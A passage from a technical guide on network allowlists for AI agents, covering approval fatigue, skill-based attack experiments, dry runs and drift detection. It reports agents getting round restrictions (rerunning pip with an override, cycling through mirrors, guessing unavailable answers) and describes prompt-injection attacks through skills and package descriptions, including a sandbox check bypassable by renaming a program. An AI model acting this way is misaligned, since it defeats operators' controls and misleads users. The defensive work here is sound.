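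The impossible task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face, which was not on the list. In 13 trials under the strict policy, the agent submitted the correct number anyway, possibly from memory. A user whose question has no published answer would get a guess that looks just as confident. Across all solvable tasks, about 59% of the failures that the policy added were runs that ran out of time, and 37% were wrong solutions. Agents rarely gave up early. Anthropic likewise found in October 2026 that Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An operator therefore can't count on the agent to report a missing host.

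Missing documentation seems to do less harm than one might expect. *DoGBench* (2026) had agents update software documentation without internet access, and its reviewers read 683 runs on items that no agent had solved. They found blocked requests in 73 runs. In 63 of those, a correct answer did not require the network, and the agent was mostly trying to install dependencies or run a checking tool. In the other ten, the agent looked for outside facts that a correct answer needed. Ten is a low count for a sample of failures, but it leaves out any agent that guessed a fact without trying to look it up.

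Web access would not have stopped all the guessing either. In a third of the submissions that *DoGBench* audited, the agent found related material, stopped before reaching the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding problems that go beyond a single repository, found search useful but insufficient, partly because search engines returned user documentation when the agent needed source code.

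### Prompts that users learn to approve

Many products prompt the user for approval when an agent tries to reach a host that isn't on the allowlist. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 48% of 107 respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. About a third had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. The study also cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts.

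If a list is too narrow, most approval prompts are for hosts the work needs, so approving them is usually right and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a request caused by prompt injection appears in the same form, after dozens of harmless ones.

Developers seem to review requests for network access least closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, and 36% said they often approved access to the internet, outside APIs or connected tools without close review. That was the highest share of the seven, compared with 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages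 matter less than the pattern.

The prompts are also partly at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the actions were approved automatically, under a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to contact api.github.com has the same problem, because the hostname doesn't show what the agent will send.

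A comparable drift occurs in code review, even though reviewers can read the whole change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on agent-written pull requests. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust alone.

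### What enforcement cost in SkillGuard's tests

The fullest measurement of protection against lost work comes from SkillGuard, the manifest system for skills. Pan and colleagues took 50 skills from a public benchmark, each with a safe version and two malicious ones. One attack blends into the skill's normal instructions, and the other is blunt. They ran three agents with and without enforcement:

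| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Blunt attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini Flash 2.5 | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 | 258 → 343 s |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 | 190 → 365 s |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 | 338 → 193 s |
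| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% | |

Task completion fell by 6.5 percentage points overall across the three agents, but the whole drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 97.6% to 78.0%. Stopping nine blended attacks on Codex CLI also prevented it from completing eight tasks, while Gemini CLI lost no completed tasks when twelve were stopped.

Run time depended on how the agent reacted to a refusal. Codex CLI tended to make a new plan, and its runs took 92% longer. Claude Code tended to stop, and its runs took 43% less time. Part of that saving came from avoiding work the agent should never have done, so enforcement would probably not speed up ordinary work. In one run without SkillGuard, an injected instruction led the agent to create a repository, invent seven commits and write a changelog from them, which took almost 20 minutes. With SkillGuard, the agent reported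 after 80 seconds that there was no repository to summarize.

Someone writing a host list can draw only limited conclusions from this experiment. SkillGuard's rules did not name domains. The test setup approved every confirmation automatically, so the results don't measure how much time users lose to prompts or how many attacks an attentive user would refuse. The task figures come from 124 runs per condition in which the skill also contained a blended attack. A task may therefore have failed because SkillGuard blocked a legitimate step or because the attack derailed the agent.

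The declarations were also better than most. Two of the researchers wrote each manifest by hand after reading the safe skill, and they could run the skill to see what it did. Pandey and colleagues found that real skill authors often leave out shell and network access, so enforcing their declarations would probably break more work than enforcement did here.

### An experiment that compares a fixed list with per-task rules

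*RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) comes closer to testing host lists directly. The researchers paired malicious skills with matching harmless ones and ran them on the agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, using DeepSeek and Kimi models. In each run, the agent sent its finished work to one approved recipient. The researchers compared runs with no control, with a fixed list modeled on AgentBound's, and with rules written for each task.

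A language model proposed those rules before the run, after reading the task and the skill. They specified a recipient, a check on the content and a limit on the amount sent. Ordinary software accepted them only if they permitted nothing beyond the fixed list, and then enforced them without consulting a model.

| Control | Attempted attacks that got through | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
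| None | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed list | 75.0% | 5.7% |
| Per-task rules | 0% | 0% |

The fixed list permitted every task's recipient, so missing hosts cannot explain the 5.7%, even though it looks like shortfall. That list also came with a budget for how much a run could send, and the blocked runs had presumably used it up before they tried to send the finished work. Under the per-task rules, a refused send did not count against the budget, which may be why no run under those rules had the problem.

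Some of the attacks sent stolen data to the task's own recipient. A host list of any width would let those through, so the per-task rules scored perfectly partly because they also checked content and amount. Narrow rules were also easy to write for these tasks because each came with a trusted statement of where the result should go, which a user's open-ended question lacks.

Even so, the experiment shows that narrower rules don't have to reduce the amount of work completed when the destination is known in advance. Harmless runs delivered their result 68.4% of the time under the per-task rules and 66.7% with no control. The same agent has not been tested on ordinary open-ended work under host lists of several widths. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for such comparisons, and argues for counting false denials, user burden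 and delay alongside the attacks prevented.

### A decision rule for one host

Without such data, an operator can still compare the two expected costs for a single host. Let n be the number of runs a month, p the share of runs that need the host, and c the cost of a run that cannot reach it. Let q be the monthly chance that someone exploits the host to cause a loss the rest of the list would have prevented, and D the size of that loss. Permitting the host makes sense if

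n × p × c > q × D

Suppose an agent runs 500 times a month and 2% of the runs need a certain documentation site. Blocking the site affects ten runs. If each costs someone 15 minutes, the team loses 2.5 hours a month, or $250 at $100 an hour. Dividing $250 by the possible loss gives the chance at which permitting and blocking cost the same:

| Loss from one incident | Break-even chance per month | Roughly, per year |
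|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.5% | 26% |
| $100,000 | 0.25% | 3% |
| $1 million | 0.025% | 0.3% |

Nobody can estimate q to a fraction of a percent, but the operator only has to decide whether it is above or below the break-even figure. For a site that only serves pages, where outsiders cannot read what the agent sends, q is probably well below 3% a year. It may well be above 3% for a public file-sharing site that an agent with customer records can reach. The operator can estimate p before enforcing the list by logging what it would have blocked.

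The 15-minute estimate may be too low because it covers only the failures that someone notices. Suppose one of the ten affected runs produces a wrong answer that later takes five hours to find and repair. The time lost each month then rises to 7.5 hours, and the break-even chance triples.

The definition of q counts only the risk that one host adds. If the list already permits all of api.github.com, an attacker already has a way out, so another host of the same kind adds little risk. An operator who applies the rule host by host could therefore admit dozens of such hosts. It is better to narrow the riskiest existing entry first, for example with path rules for GitHub, and then judge the new host against the narrowed list.

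### Options between allowing and refusing

Much of the conflict disappears if the agent can reach a host only at certain times or in certain ways.

#### Separate lists for set-up and work

Codex's cloud tasks go online for set-up, then run offline unless the operator enables access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the service removes stored secrets before the second phase begins. This arrangement suits work whose software needs are known in advance, and it would have served many of the blocked requests in *DoGBench*, which mostly concerned dependencies and checking tools. But an agent that finds midway that it needs another package cannot download it while offline. A malicious package could also steal the secrets during set-up, though limiting that phase to a short list of registries reduces the risk.

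#### Per-task lists

*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a coding benchmark in which each task declares the domains its agent may reach, and a task that declares none gets no proxy. Cloudflare's sandboxes accept a list of hosts as a parameter, so a platform can give each sandbox its own list. The dependency agent's first task could check pypi.org, and the agent would get access to slack.com only if it found a new release.

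Someone has to write all these lists, and a model can draft them. The safeguard that Gao and colleagues used also protects these drafts against injected instructions, because a model that can only narrow a fixed list cannot add the attacker's site. The fixed list still has to contain every site that any task may need.

#### Read-only methods

An allowlist can limit a host to read-only requests when an agent has nothing to submit, as with documentation sites and package lookups, although these requests can still carry data in their URLs. *codex-network-proxy* describes a "limited" mode for this in the Codex proxy, and Willison quotes OpenAI's advice to permit only necessary domains and methods.

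#### Cached search

By default, Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, without fetching the live page. The agent can therefore consult sites that are not on its list without sending a planted page's server a request that could carry stolen data. OpenAI permits only this mode in its own deployment. The results may still contain injected instructions, so OpenAI advises treating them as untrusted. The index may also be out of date, so it is unsuitable for the dependency agent's main job of finding new releases.

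*Who Grades the Agent?* points out that search run on the model provider's servers doesn't pass through the operator's proxy, so its benchmark forwards only requests for model output by default. Operators who rely on a host list need to configure search separately, or the agent may have live web access that the list doesn't show.

#### Approval for unfamiliar domains

Under OpenAI's internal policy, when an agent requests an unfamiliar domain, the user can approve it once or for the rest of the session. In the worked example, ten prompts at a minute each would take ten minutes a month, far less than the 2.5 hours lost to blocking. But twenty such hosts would produce 200 prompts a month, and users would start approving them without reading them. A host that keeps coming up belongs on either the allowlist or the denylist.

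OpenAI reduces interruptions by sending many requests to a second model for review. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead, high-risk ones need enough authorization from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical ones. If the review itself fails, the action doesn't run. The extra model calls add to the cost, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that attackers can subvert such reviewers too. It also notes that approval systems rarely consider what access the agent already has or how often it has asked. Users could judge a request better if the prompt included "this agent has read your private repository" as well as the hostname.

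None of this helps an agent that works overnight, because nobody is there to answer. If the agent tries to reach a host that isn't on the list, the run stalls or fails, so the dependency agent needs its three hosts on the list from the start.

### Strict and broad defaults

On a user's own machine, OpenAI's Codex runs commands without internet access unless the user asks for it. The main argument for this strict default is that its mistakes can be seen and fixed. A refused connection appears in a log and an operator can correct the list, whereas an unneeded host on the list causes no failure. OpenAI uses its logs to track how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and so to see where its settings need tuning.

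The argument is strongest for agents with a fixed job, particularly if they hold private data, read text from strangers and run unattended. The dependency agent meets all these conditions and loses nothing with an exact list. Some agents need a closed network for a different reason. In an early version of *DoGBench* with web access, 26 of 85 runs retrieved the human-written answer to the task, so the researchers kept the final test offline.

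One argument for broad defaults is that people approve everything or turn the protection off when a list keeps blocking their work. In Codex's local sandbox, a user who switches on network access without enabling the proxy gets unrestricted access, so one change can replace the strictest setting with the loosest. A list of 200 common development hosts would protect that user better than an empty list they have disabled. Broad lists also prevent some of the wrong answers and wasteful detours that blocked requests cause without a clear network error.

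A wide allowlist suits exploratory work where the agent has little to leak. For example, a research assistant that reads public sources in a disposable sandbox, with no credentials or private files, can have nearly open access to the web. An attacker could still feed it false information or misuse its connection, but would have no private data to steal.

General coding assistants are the hard case because they have access to a private repository and must handle questions nobody can predict. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes common deployments as trading excessive access against friction at run time, and these agents do face that trade-off. A sensible starting point is to allow a short list of the project's known services, install packages during a set-up phase, use cached search for documentation, and require approval for everything else. If approval prompts become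 frequent, the operator can apply the decision rule to the hosts that cause most of them, before users start approving out of habit.

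## Testing a derived list before it blocks anything

A dry run evaluates an allowlist against real or recorded traffic and logs each connection the list would have blocked, while letting all of them through. It shows an operator how often the work needs an unlisted host before anyone loses a run to a refused connection. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose tasks that cover the agent's ordinary work and its rare branches, and record every connection the agent makes while doing them.
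2. Evaluate the compiled list against the recording.
3. Sort each would-be block. It is a missing declaration if the work needs the host, an unnecessary call if the work succeeds without it, and a suspicious call if nothing in the task explains it.
4. Add the missing hosts to the declaration, compile the list again and repeat the test on new tasks.
5. When the only would-be blocks left are ones the operator wants, enforce the list in stages.

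The test tasks have to be new, because a recording that someone used to draft the declaration will always pass. Corrections go into the declaration, because the next compilation would overwrite any edit to the list.

A hostname alone is rarely enough to judge whether the list should block a request. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* describes a display that also shows the port, the requesting program and, if available, the HTTP method and path. StepSecurity's *How to Fix a Blocked Endpoint in Your Workflow* suggests asking whether the host belongs to a known service, whether the step that called it has a reason to, and whether someone recently updated a dependency. The guide treats any host that a developer can explain as safe to add. That is too permissive for a list meant to be exact, because a developer can easily explain a library's usage reporting even though the work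 doesn't need it. If nobody can explain the host, StepSecurity advises leaving it off the list, notifying the security team and reverting recent dependency changes to see whether the call disappears.

The operator can use the log to find entries missing from the list, but not unneeded ones, because an unneeded entry never causes a would-be block. To find those, the operator has to check separately for entries that no run contacted.

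### Replaying recorded traffic

Agent Assembly is a system for enforcing policies on AI agents. Agent Assembly's *Enforce an egress policy* documents a command, `aasm policy simulate`, that reads a log with one recorded request per line and reports what the policy would have decided about each. In the documentation's example, the list permits api.openai.com and `*.githubusercontent.com`, and the log holds three requests:

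| Request | Simulator | Live proxy |
|---|---|---|
| POST to api.openai.com | allow | allow |
| POST to evil.example.com | deny | deny |
| GET from raw.githubusercontent.com | deny | allow |

The last row is a false alarm. The simulator compares hostnames as exact strings, while the proxy that enforces the list supports wildcards. Agent Assembly therefore advises checking any denial of a wildcard host against the live proxy. This mismatch only wastes a reviewer's time. A simulator that allowed hosts the proxy blocks would do more harm, because the blocks would stay hidden until enforcement began. Where possible, a dry run should use the same matching code as the enforcement point.

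The command can also evaluate live traffic for a fixed period, 60 seconds in the documentation's example. A minute may be enough for a busy service, but an agent that runs once a day needs a period that covers a whole run.

A team could use a saved recording as a regression test, replaying it whenever someone edits the declaration and rejecting any edit that would block a known good request. The simulator can write its report to a file, and a script can act on its exit status, so the check can run automatically. The recording should also include a request that the list must refuse. Agent Assembly's proxy treats an empty allowlist as no restriction, so a compilation error that emptied the list would open the network. With both kinds of request in the recording, an empty list would produce at least one wrong result, whether the simulator allowed everything or blocked everything.

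### Report-only and audit modes

Web developers have long tested policies before enforcing them. With Content Security Policy, a site's owner lists the sources from which a browser may load scripts, images and other content for a page. Mozilla (2010) described a "report-only" mode in which the browser blocks nothing but reports violations to an address the owner chooses, so the owner can measure how much the policy would break. The owner can also test a future revision of a policy this way. An operator could likewise enforce the old version of an agent's list while logging what the new one would block.

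According to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, report-only mode has no effect unless the owner specifies where reports should go. A lack of reports could therefore mean that nothing violated the policy or that the owner forgot to set a destination. Deliberately violating the policy at the start of the test would show whether reports are arriving.

StepSecurity's *Harden-Runner* is closer to an agent's allowlist. It monitors the machines that automatically build and test software, which hold source code and credentials and run code from strangers. In audit mode, it logs outbound connections, links each one to the step that made it, and recommends an allowlist based on the job's current and past runs. In block mode, it blocks connections that aren't on the list.

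Moving from audit mode to blocking is the hard part. Kumar (2026), in *Introducing deny list egress policies for Harden-Runner*, writes that many workflows stay in audit mode for months. A job's real list of hosts is longer than anyone expects, an incomplete list makes builds fail, and the team that owns the build rarely wants to be responsible for the failures. It therefore helps to decide before the dry run how many clean runs will be enough to start blocking.

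### How many runs to record

Suppose the work needs a certain host in a share p of runs. If the runs are independent, the host stays unseen after n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Share of runs that need the host | Unseen after 10 runs | After 50 | After 150 | Runs needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0 | 29 |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 5% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 47% | 598 |

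The number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by p. The same arithmetic applies to removing entries, since a host that none of 50 runs contacted may still be needed by 2% of runs.

Operators usually care more about how often the whole list will fail than about any single host. If 150 new runs in a row need no unlisted host, the share of runs that do need one is below 2% with 95% confidence. An agent that runs 500 times a month could still have up to ten broken runs in that time. The count should start again after each correction, because the runs that exposed a missing host can't show that the corrected list is complete.

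StepSecurity's *Baseline* similarly classifies a job's set of destinations as stable after 100 runs without a change, and unstable if the set changed within the last 50. A host that 2% of runs need has a 13% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, so a stable baseline can still be incomplete. StepSecurity's *How should I reduce the number of Harden-Runner anomalous endpoint alerts* recommends five to ten runs before judging the volume of alerts, which is far too few to justify blocking.

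#### Why runs are not independent

The formula assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to need the host. Real runs depart from this in several ways. StepSecurity lists rare triggers, such as software releases, among the common causes of late discoveries. If a team publishes a release every three months, 150 runs between releases will not reveal which hosts a release needs, even if releases account for 2% of runs over the year.

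Some CDNs also rotate their subdomains between runs, so each run may contact a hostname that no earlier run used, and recording for longer won't produce a complete list of exact names. Hostnames can depend on the project too. StepSecurity found, when its users tried to add the addresses where GitHub's build system stores cached files to their lists, that these addresses differ between repositories, so recording runs on one repository would not reveal the address another uses.

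Many runs can also change at once. On November 8, 2024, StepSecurity's monitoring began detecting connections to api.ipify.org from workflows at several customers that had never contacted that host before. All the calls came from GitHub-hosted machines. Even thousands of runs recorded the week before would not have included the host, because the runs shared a platform and the new calls appeared across it at the same time. The pattern also helped with triage, since the same new host at several unrelated companies points to something they share.

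Choosing the test tasks deliberately can reveal a rarely contacted host sooner than recording ordinary runs for longer. The dependency agent runs about once a day, so 150 ordinary runs would take five months. If it contacts an extra host only when a release fixes a security flaw, the team can prepare test projects with such a release waiting. If a fifth of the test runs use one of these projects, 14 runs give a 95% chance of revealing the host.

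### Limits of a dry run

A dry run logs the requests that the list would block but still lets them through. If a package description tells the agent to upload the source code and the agent complies, the attacker gets the code. The first dry runs therefore need the same kind of test environment as the drafting runs, without private data.

Teams can block some traffic while they are still only logging the rest. StepSecurity maintains a list of domains and addresses tied to active attacks, and Harden-Runner blocks them even in audit mode and even if a customer's allowlist permits them. Kumar suggests that teams also block hosts they know their builds never need, such as public paste sites, while they work towards a full allowlist.

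The log also omits attacks that use permitted hosts. Kumar describes malware that stole credentials and used the victim's own access token to publish them in new public GitHub repositories. A dry run of a list that permits github.com would not have flagged those uploads.

An agent may also behave differently once the list starts blocking requests. In a lab exercise from Collabnix, Python's installer refused to install a package because the operating system managed the Python environment, so the agent reran the command with an option that overrides the refusal. A recording in which the first command succeeded would not have included the second. Agents in the *Permission Denied* benchmark responded similarly to network blocks by trying one mirror after another, and a recording made with open access would contain none of those mirrors.

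A replay treats every request as if the earlier ones had gone through, so its count of would-be blocks is a poor forecast of how many requests enforcement will block. A missing host that appears once in the log might cause dozens of retries under enforcement. Or the agent might give up at the first refusal and never make the other ten requests that the log shows as blocked.

For this reason, the first stage of enforcement should repeat the test tasks with blocking on, still without private data. The operator can then check whether the agent finishes, what it tries after a refusal and how long it takes. Next, the operator could turn on blocking for one real project, at a time when someone is available to fix the declaration, and then for the rest. When someone adds a dependency, StepSecurity advises returning to audit mode to find the hosts it contacts before blocking again. For an agent with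 private data, it would be safer to test the new dependency in a separate environment and keep enforcing the old list on real work.

### Checking that the list is in force

The simplest check is to send two requests from where the agent runs: one to a permitted host, which should succeed, and one to an unlisted host, which should fail. Both are needed because the request to the unlisted host would also fail if the network were down, and the request to the permitted host would also succeed if nothing were enforcing the list.

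Anthropic provides a container for Claude Code that tests its firewall each time it starts. In a copy of the script on CodeFactor, the script installs its rules, then requests example.com and stops with an error if the request succeeds. It then requests api.github.com and reports an error if it can't connect. However, any failure to reach example.com counts as a pass, including an outage at the site.

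GitLab has published a more thorough test for its agents, the Sandbox Probe. The agent runs two fixed scripts and posts their output without choosing the checks or interpreting the results, so the outcome doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The main script makes 14 checks of the settings, the file restrictions and the network. It requests each test domain in three ways and records the proxy's refusal, which is better evidence of a block than a timeout. Its author ran it in both of GitLab's modes for combining project and administrator rules:

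| Domain | Flexible | Strict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| gitlab.com | allowed | allowed | part of the fixed baseline |
| registry.npmjs.org | allowed | allowed | in the recommended bundle |
| pypi.org | blocked | blocked | in the bundle, but the project denies it |
| example.com | allowed | blocked | the project's own entry, which strict mode ignores |
| httpbin.org | blocked | blocked | on no list |

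All 14 checks gave the expected results in both modes on October 16, 2026, and again in flexible mode on November 17. Teams can substitute their own domains and mark whether each should pass or fail. The refusal message doesn't identify the rule responsible, so pypi.org and httpbin.org produce the same message even though they are refused for different reasons.

The first line of the probe's report is the most important because it shows whether the sandbox is active. By default, GitLab still runs a job that cannot create the sandbox and only logs a warning. Version 19.6 added a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes such a job fail instead. Projects cannot override this setting in their configuration file. However, it checks for a command called `srt`, so a project that uses its own container image or a setup script could get past the check by giving another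 program that name. GitLab recommends restricting the traffic outside the job as well, for example with a firewall on the host machine.

A policy file is weak evidence that the policy is being enforced. In StepSecurity's central policy store, a policy can contain a full allowlist but still be set to audit, or not be attached to any repository. In Collabnix's exercise, a new rule takes effect only after the user restarts the sandbox. GitHub says the network settings in GitHub Agentic Workflows still redact links to unlisted domains when the firewall is off, so a redacted link doesn't prove that the firewall is working.

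The two requests can both give the right result even when the agent cannot work, because only a complete task tests everything the agent needs. GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026) describes an incident in which agent workflows failed to start with the sandbox on. They needed a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions, and the sandbox's proxy didn't support the request that opens one. The connection was to GitLab's own hosts, which are always on the list, so an ordinary web request would have succeeded.

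### Which processes the list covers

A test run from the shell checks only the restrictions on shell commands. The firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent applies to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, but GitHub states that it doesn't apply to MCP servers or to the configured setup steps. If the dependency agent ran there and posted its notes through an MCP server, a shell command would correctly fail to reach example.com, but the server could contact any host. When the firewall blocks a request, the agent adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command, but a tool outside the firewall could contact an unlisted host without triggering a warning.

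The firewall in GitHub Agentic Workflows has wider coverage because it wraps the whole run of the Copilot command-line program. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* shows how to run a single command inside that firewall without starting an agent. The example permits github.com and requests a page from api.github.com. Running a second command that requests a page from an unlisted host would complete the test.

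GitLab's sandbox doesn't cover a project's setup script, which runs before the sandbox starts and has access to the user's tokens. GitLab says requests to private network addresses don't pass through the proxy either, so the probe cannot test whether the agent can reach a company's internal machines. An operator should make the two test requests from every kind of process the agent uses, including each MCP server and any built-in web tool, and test internal addresses separately.

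### The dependency agent's dry run

Suppose the team runs the dependency agent 60 times on a copy of a public project, with a test chat workspace and no private code. The list permits api.github.com, pypi.org, slack.com and the model provider, and matches exact hostnames. Some of the test projects have a security release waiting. The invented log contains four destinations that the list would have blocked:

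| Destination | Runs | What made the request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| hooks.slack.com | 12 | chat tool, when a release fixed a security flaw | missing declaration: add it |
| telemetry.example.com | 60 | a library, at start-up | unnecessary call: keep blocked and turn off usage reporting |
| files.pythonhosted.org | 5 | `pip`, in a shell command | unnecessary call: keep blocked and change the agent's instructions |
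| 203.0.113.10, port 8443 | 1 | a script the agent wrote after reading a package description | suspicious call: keep blocked and investigate |

The number of runs that contact a host doesn't show whether the host should be allowed. Every run contacted the telemetry host, though the work doesn't need it. The chat tool needs hooks.slack.com to send urgent notices, which are part of the job but would come up in perhaps 1% of ordinary runs. Sixty ordinary runs would have missed hooks.slack.com more often than not. Adding it to the allowlist creates little new risk, since an outsider with a Slack workspace could already receive data through slack.com.

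Whether to allow the installer's requests is harder to decide. In five runs, the model chose to install the new release to see whether it worked. The team thinks the project's own tests should cover that, so it repeats those five tasks with the host blocked and confirms that the agent still opens the pull request without spending an hour trying mirrors.

For the last entry, the team saves the run's records and finds instructions hidden in the package description. The dry run didn't block the request, so the script sent the attacker a copy of the project, which was already public. The team reports the package to the index and removes the files the script left behind.

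The team then adds hooks.slack.com to the declaration, compiles the list and starts a new set of runs. Before the agent gets access to the private repository, the team turns on blocking and requests pypi.org and example.com from both the shell and the chat tool's server. If the server can still reach example.com, the team has to restrict that server separately before giving the agent access.

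## Detecting when the list no longer matches the agent

An allowlist that passed its dry run can go out of date with the next change to the agent, its tools or the services it contacts. Drift is the growing mismatch between the declaration, the list in force and the hosts the agent actually contacts. (Bhardwaj uses "behavioral drift" for something else, an agent's actions gradually departing from its specification over a long session.)

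| What changes | What stays the same | Signal | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's code, tools or instructions | the declaration | refusals of a new host, or an entry with no traffic | count refusals by host, report unused entries, review a tool again when its version or description changes |
| the declaration | the generated list | a freshly compiled list differs from the saved one | recompile automatically and fail on a difference |
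| the list in force | the generated list | the two have different hashes | read back the deployed list and compare |
| a destination's owner, address or function | its name | usually nothing in the project's files or logs | watch who controls the domain, and review entries periodically |

### Comparing the declaration with the generated list

Many teams use continuous integration, which runs automatic checks whenever someone proposes a change to a project. One of those checks can compile the declaration again and compare the result with the saved list:

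```text
derive declaration.yaml > fresh.txt
diff generated.txt fresh.txt
```

If the files differ, `diff` returns an error and the build fails. The developer then has to submit the new list with the new declaration, and the reviewer sees which hosts changed. ForgeOS's *Agent Contract* describes the same routine for files that an application framework generates to explain a project to coding agents. Developers change the source, regenerate the files and run a check command.

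The compiler must always produce the same output from the same input, so it should sort the hosts and pin the version of each ecosystem group. Otherwise, a vendor's change to the `python` group could make a developer's build fail after an unrelated edit. A separate scheduled job can try the latest groups and show the team which hosts an upgrade would add.

GitHub uses a check that takes less work for its Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's *Frontmatter Hash Specification* (2026), the compiler computes a hash of the workflow's settings, including imported files and the versions of the compiler, firewall and MCP gateway. When the workflow runs, a script recomputes the hash and opens a GitHub issue if the two differ. This detects that someone edited the `network` field without recompiling, but not which hosts are affected. It would also miss an edit made directly to the compiled file, because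 the settings' hash would not change. Recompiling and comparing the output would find that edit.

GitHub warns that the hash does not protect against tampering, since anyone who can write to the repository can change the settings and recompile. The hash also produces false alarms when the firewall is upgraded, because the upgrade invalidates every workflow's hash at once. GitHub recommends recompiling all the workflows in the same pull request as the upgrade.

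### Comparing the generated list with the list in force

The enforcement point may be applying rules that differ from the file in the repository. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software, lets an operator replace the network rules of a running sandbox without a restart. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* documents a command that shows the current policy with its version, hash and status, and another that lists earlier revisions. A deployment script should check the exit code of each update, because an update can fail validation or time out. If an administrator has set a global policy, it replaces every sandbox's own policy, so the team needs to compare its generated list with the policy in effect.

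Both hashes have to come from text in the same form. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) describes getting this wrong when checking stored hashes of MCP server descriptions. The program that stored them had stripped surrounding whitespace before hashing, but the check hashed the raw text and falsely reported 34 entries as outdated. With OpenShell, the team would have to remove the version, hash and status lines from the policy before comparing it.

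Matching hashes show that the enforcement point has the right list. To check that it applies the list, the team still needs to send the two test requests from the previous section.

### When the agent or its tools change

If the agent changes and nobody updates the declaration, the declaration and both copies of the list still agree, so comparing them won't reveal the change. Editing the agent's instructions is enough to cause this. GitHub's *Editing Workflows* explains that a workflow loads its instructions when it runs, so edits to them take effect without recompiling. For example, someone could tell the dependency agent to summarize release notes from readthedocs.org, and the next run would try to reach an undeclared host. GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* describes an `inlined-imports` option that extends the hash to the instructions. Every edit to them then triggers a warning, but recompiling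 won't add the host unless someone also declares it.

#### Dependencies

Dependencies can change which hosts an agent contacts, even if nobody edits the agent. Unless a project pins a dependency to an exact version, the next installation may fetch newer code that contacts new hosts. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills with dependencies, or 99%, left at least one unpinned. A declaration written for such a skill describes the versions its author had installed at the time.

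*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a far lower figure, with unpinned or unverified dependencies in about 3% of 14,353 MCP servers. The studies cover different software, and Kraishan's denominator includes servers with no dependencies. His scanner also looked for version specifiers with no constraint, so it probably did not flag ranges such as "version 2 or later", which still allow new code.

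OWASP lists "update drift" among its ten main risks for agent skills and recommends immutable pinning and hash verification. Pinning lets the team choose when to install an update and test it first, though the update can still add hosts. It also delays security fixes until someone installs the update.

#### Remote tools

Pinning a version has much less effect on a tool that runs on someone else's server. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to a set of MCP tools repeatedly over 77 days, and the behavior of seven tools drifted without any change in the version pin. Kraishan found that none of the 72,606 version records in the official MCP registry contains a tool definition, so checking the registry can't replace checking the server. An operator can instead hash the tool names, descriptions and parameters that the server returns when the agent connects, and require a new review when the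 hash changes.

That check misses changes to a tool's code when its description stays the same. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tool definitions, gives the example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number while its provider adds code to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the matches. Nothing prompts the client to ask for approval again. If the tool uploads the files to a new host, the proxy refuses the connection and the refusal appears in the log, but an upload to the wallpaper service's own host, which the list permits, looks normal.

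#### How often to review tools

Tools change often enough to require regular reviews. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 54.6% of the tools in the initial versions of its servers had been modified or deprecated in the latest versions. Bharti tracked the official registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. At that rate, a team with 20 servers would have two or three changed entries to review each month.

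In Bharti's test on registry descriptions, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes found only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, even though the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. This method also could not find changes in newly listed servers. Registry descriptions are short summaries, not the tool descriptions that a model reads. Bharti recommends reviewing a description whenever its hash changes and periodically checking the whole catalog.

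### What refusals show

When an agent starts to need an undeclared host, the first sign is usually a refused connection in the proxy's log. An alert should count the runs in which the proxy refused each host rather than individual refusals, because one missing host can cause dozens of retries in a single run. GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* documents a command that compares runs and lists new domains, removed domains and domains that changed between allowed and denied. GitHub also gives the instructions for a weekly agent that checks the last ten runs for newly denied domains.

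OpenAI uses logs to tune its own Codex rollout. Codex can export the proxy's allow and deny events, along with user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and MCP server usage. OpenAI has not published the block rates or the changes it made, so outsiders can't judge how well the tuning works.

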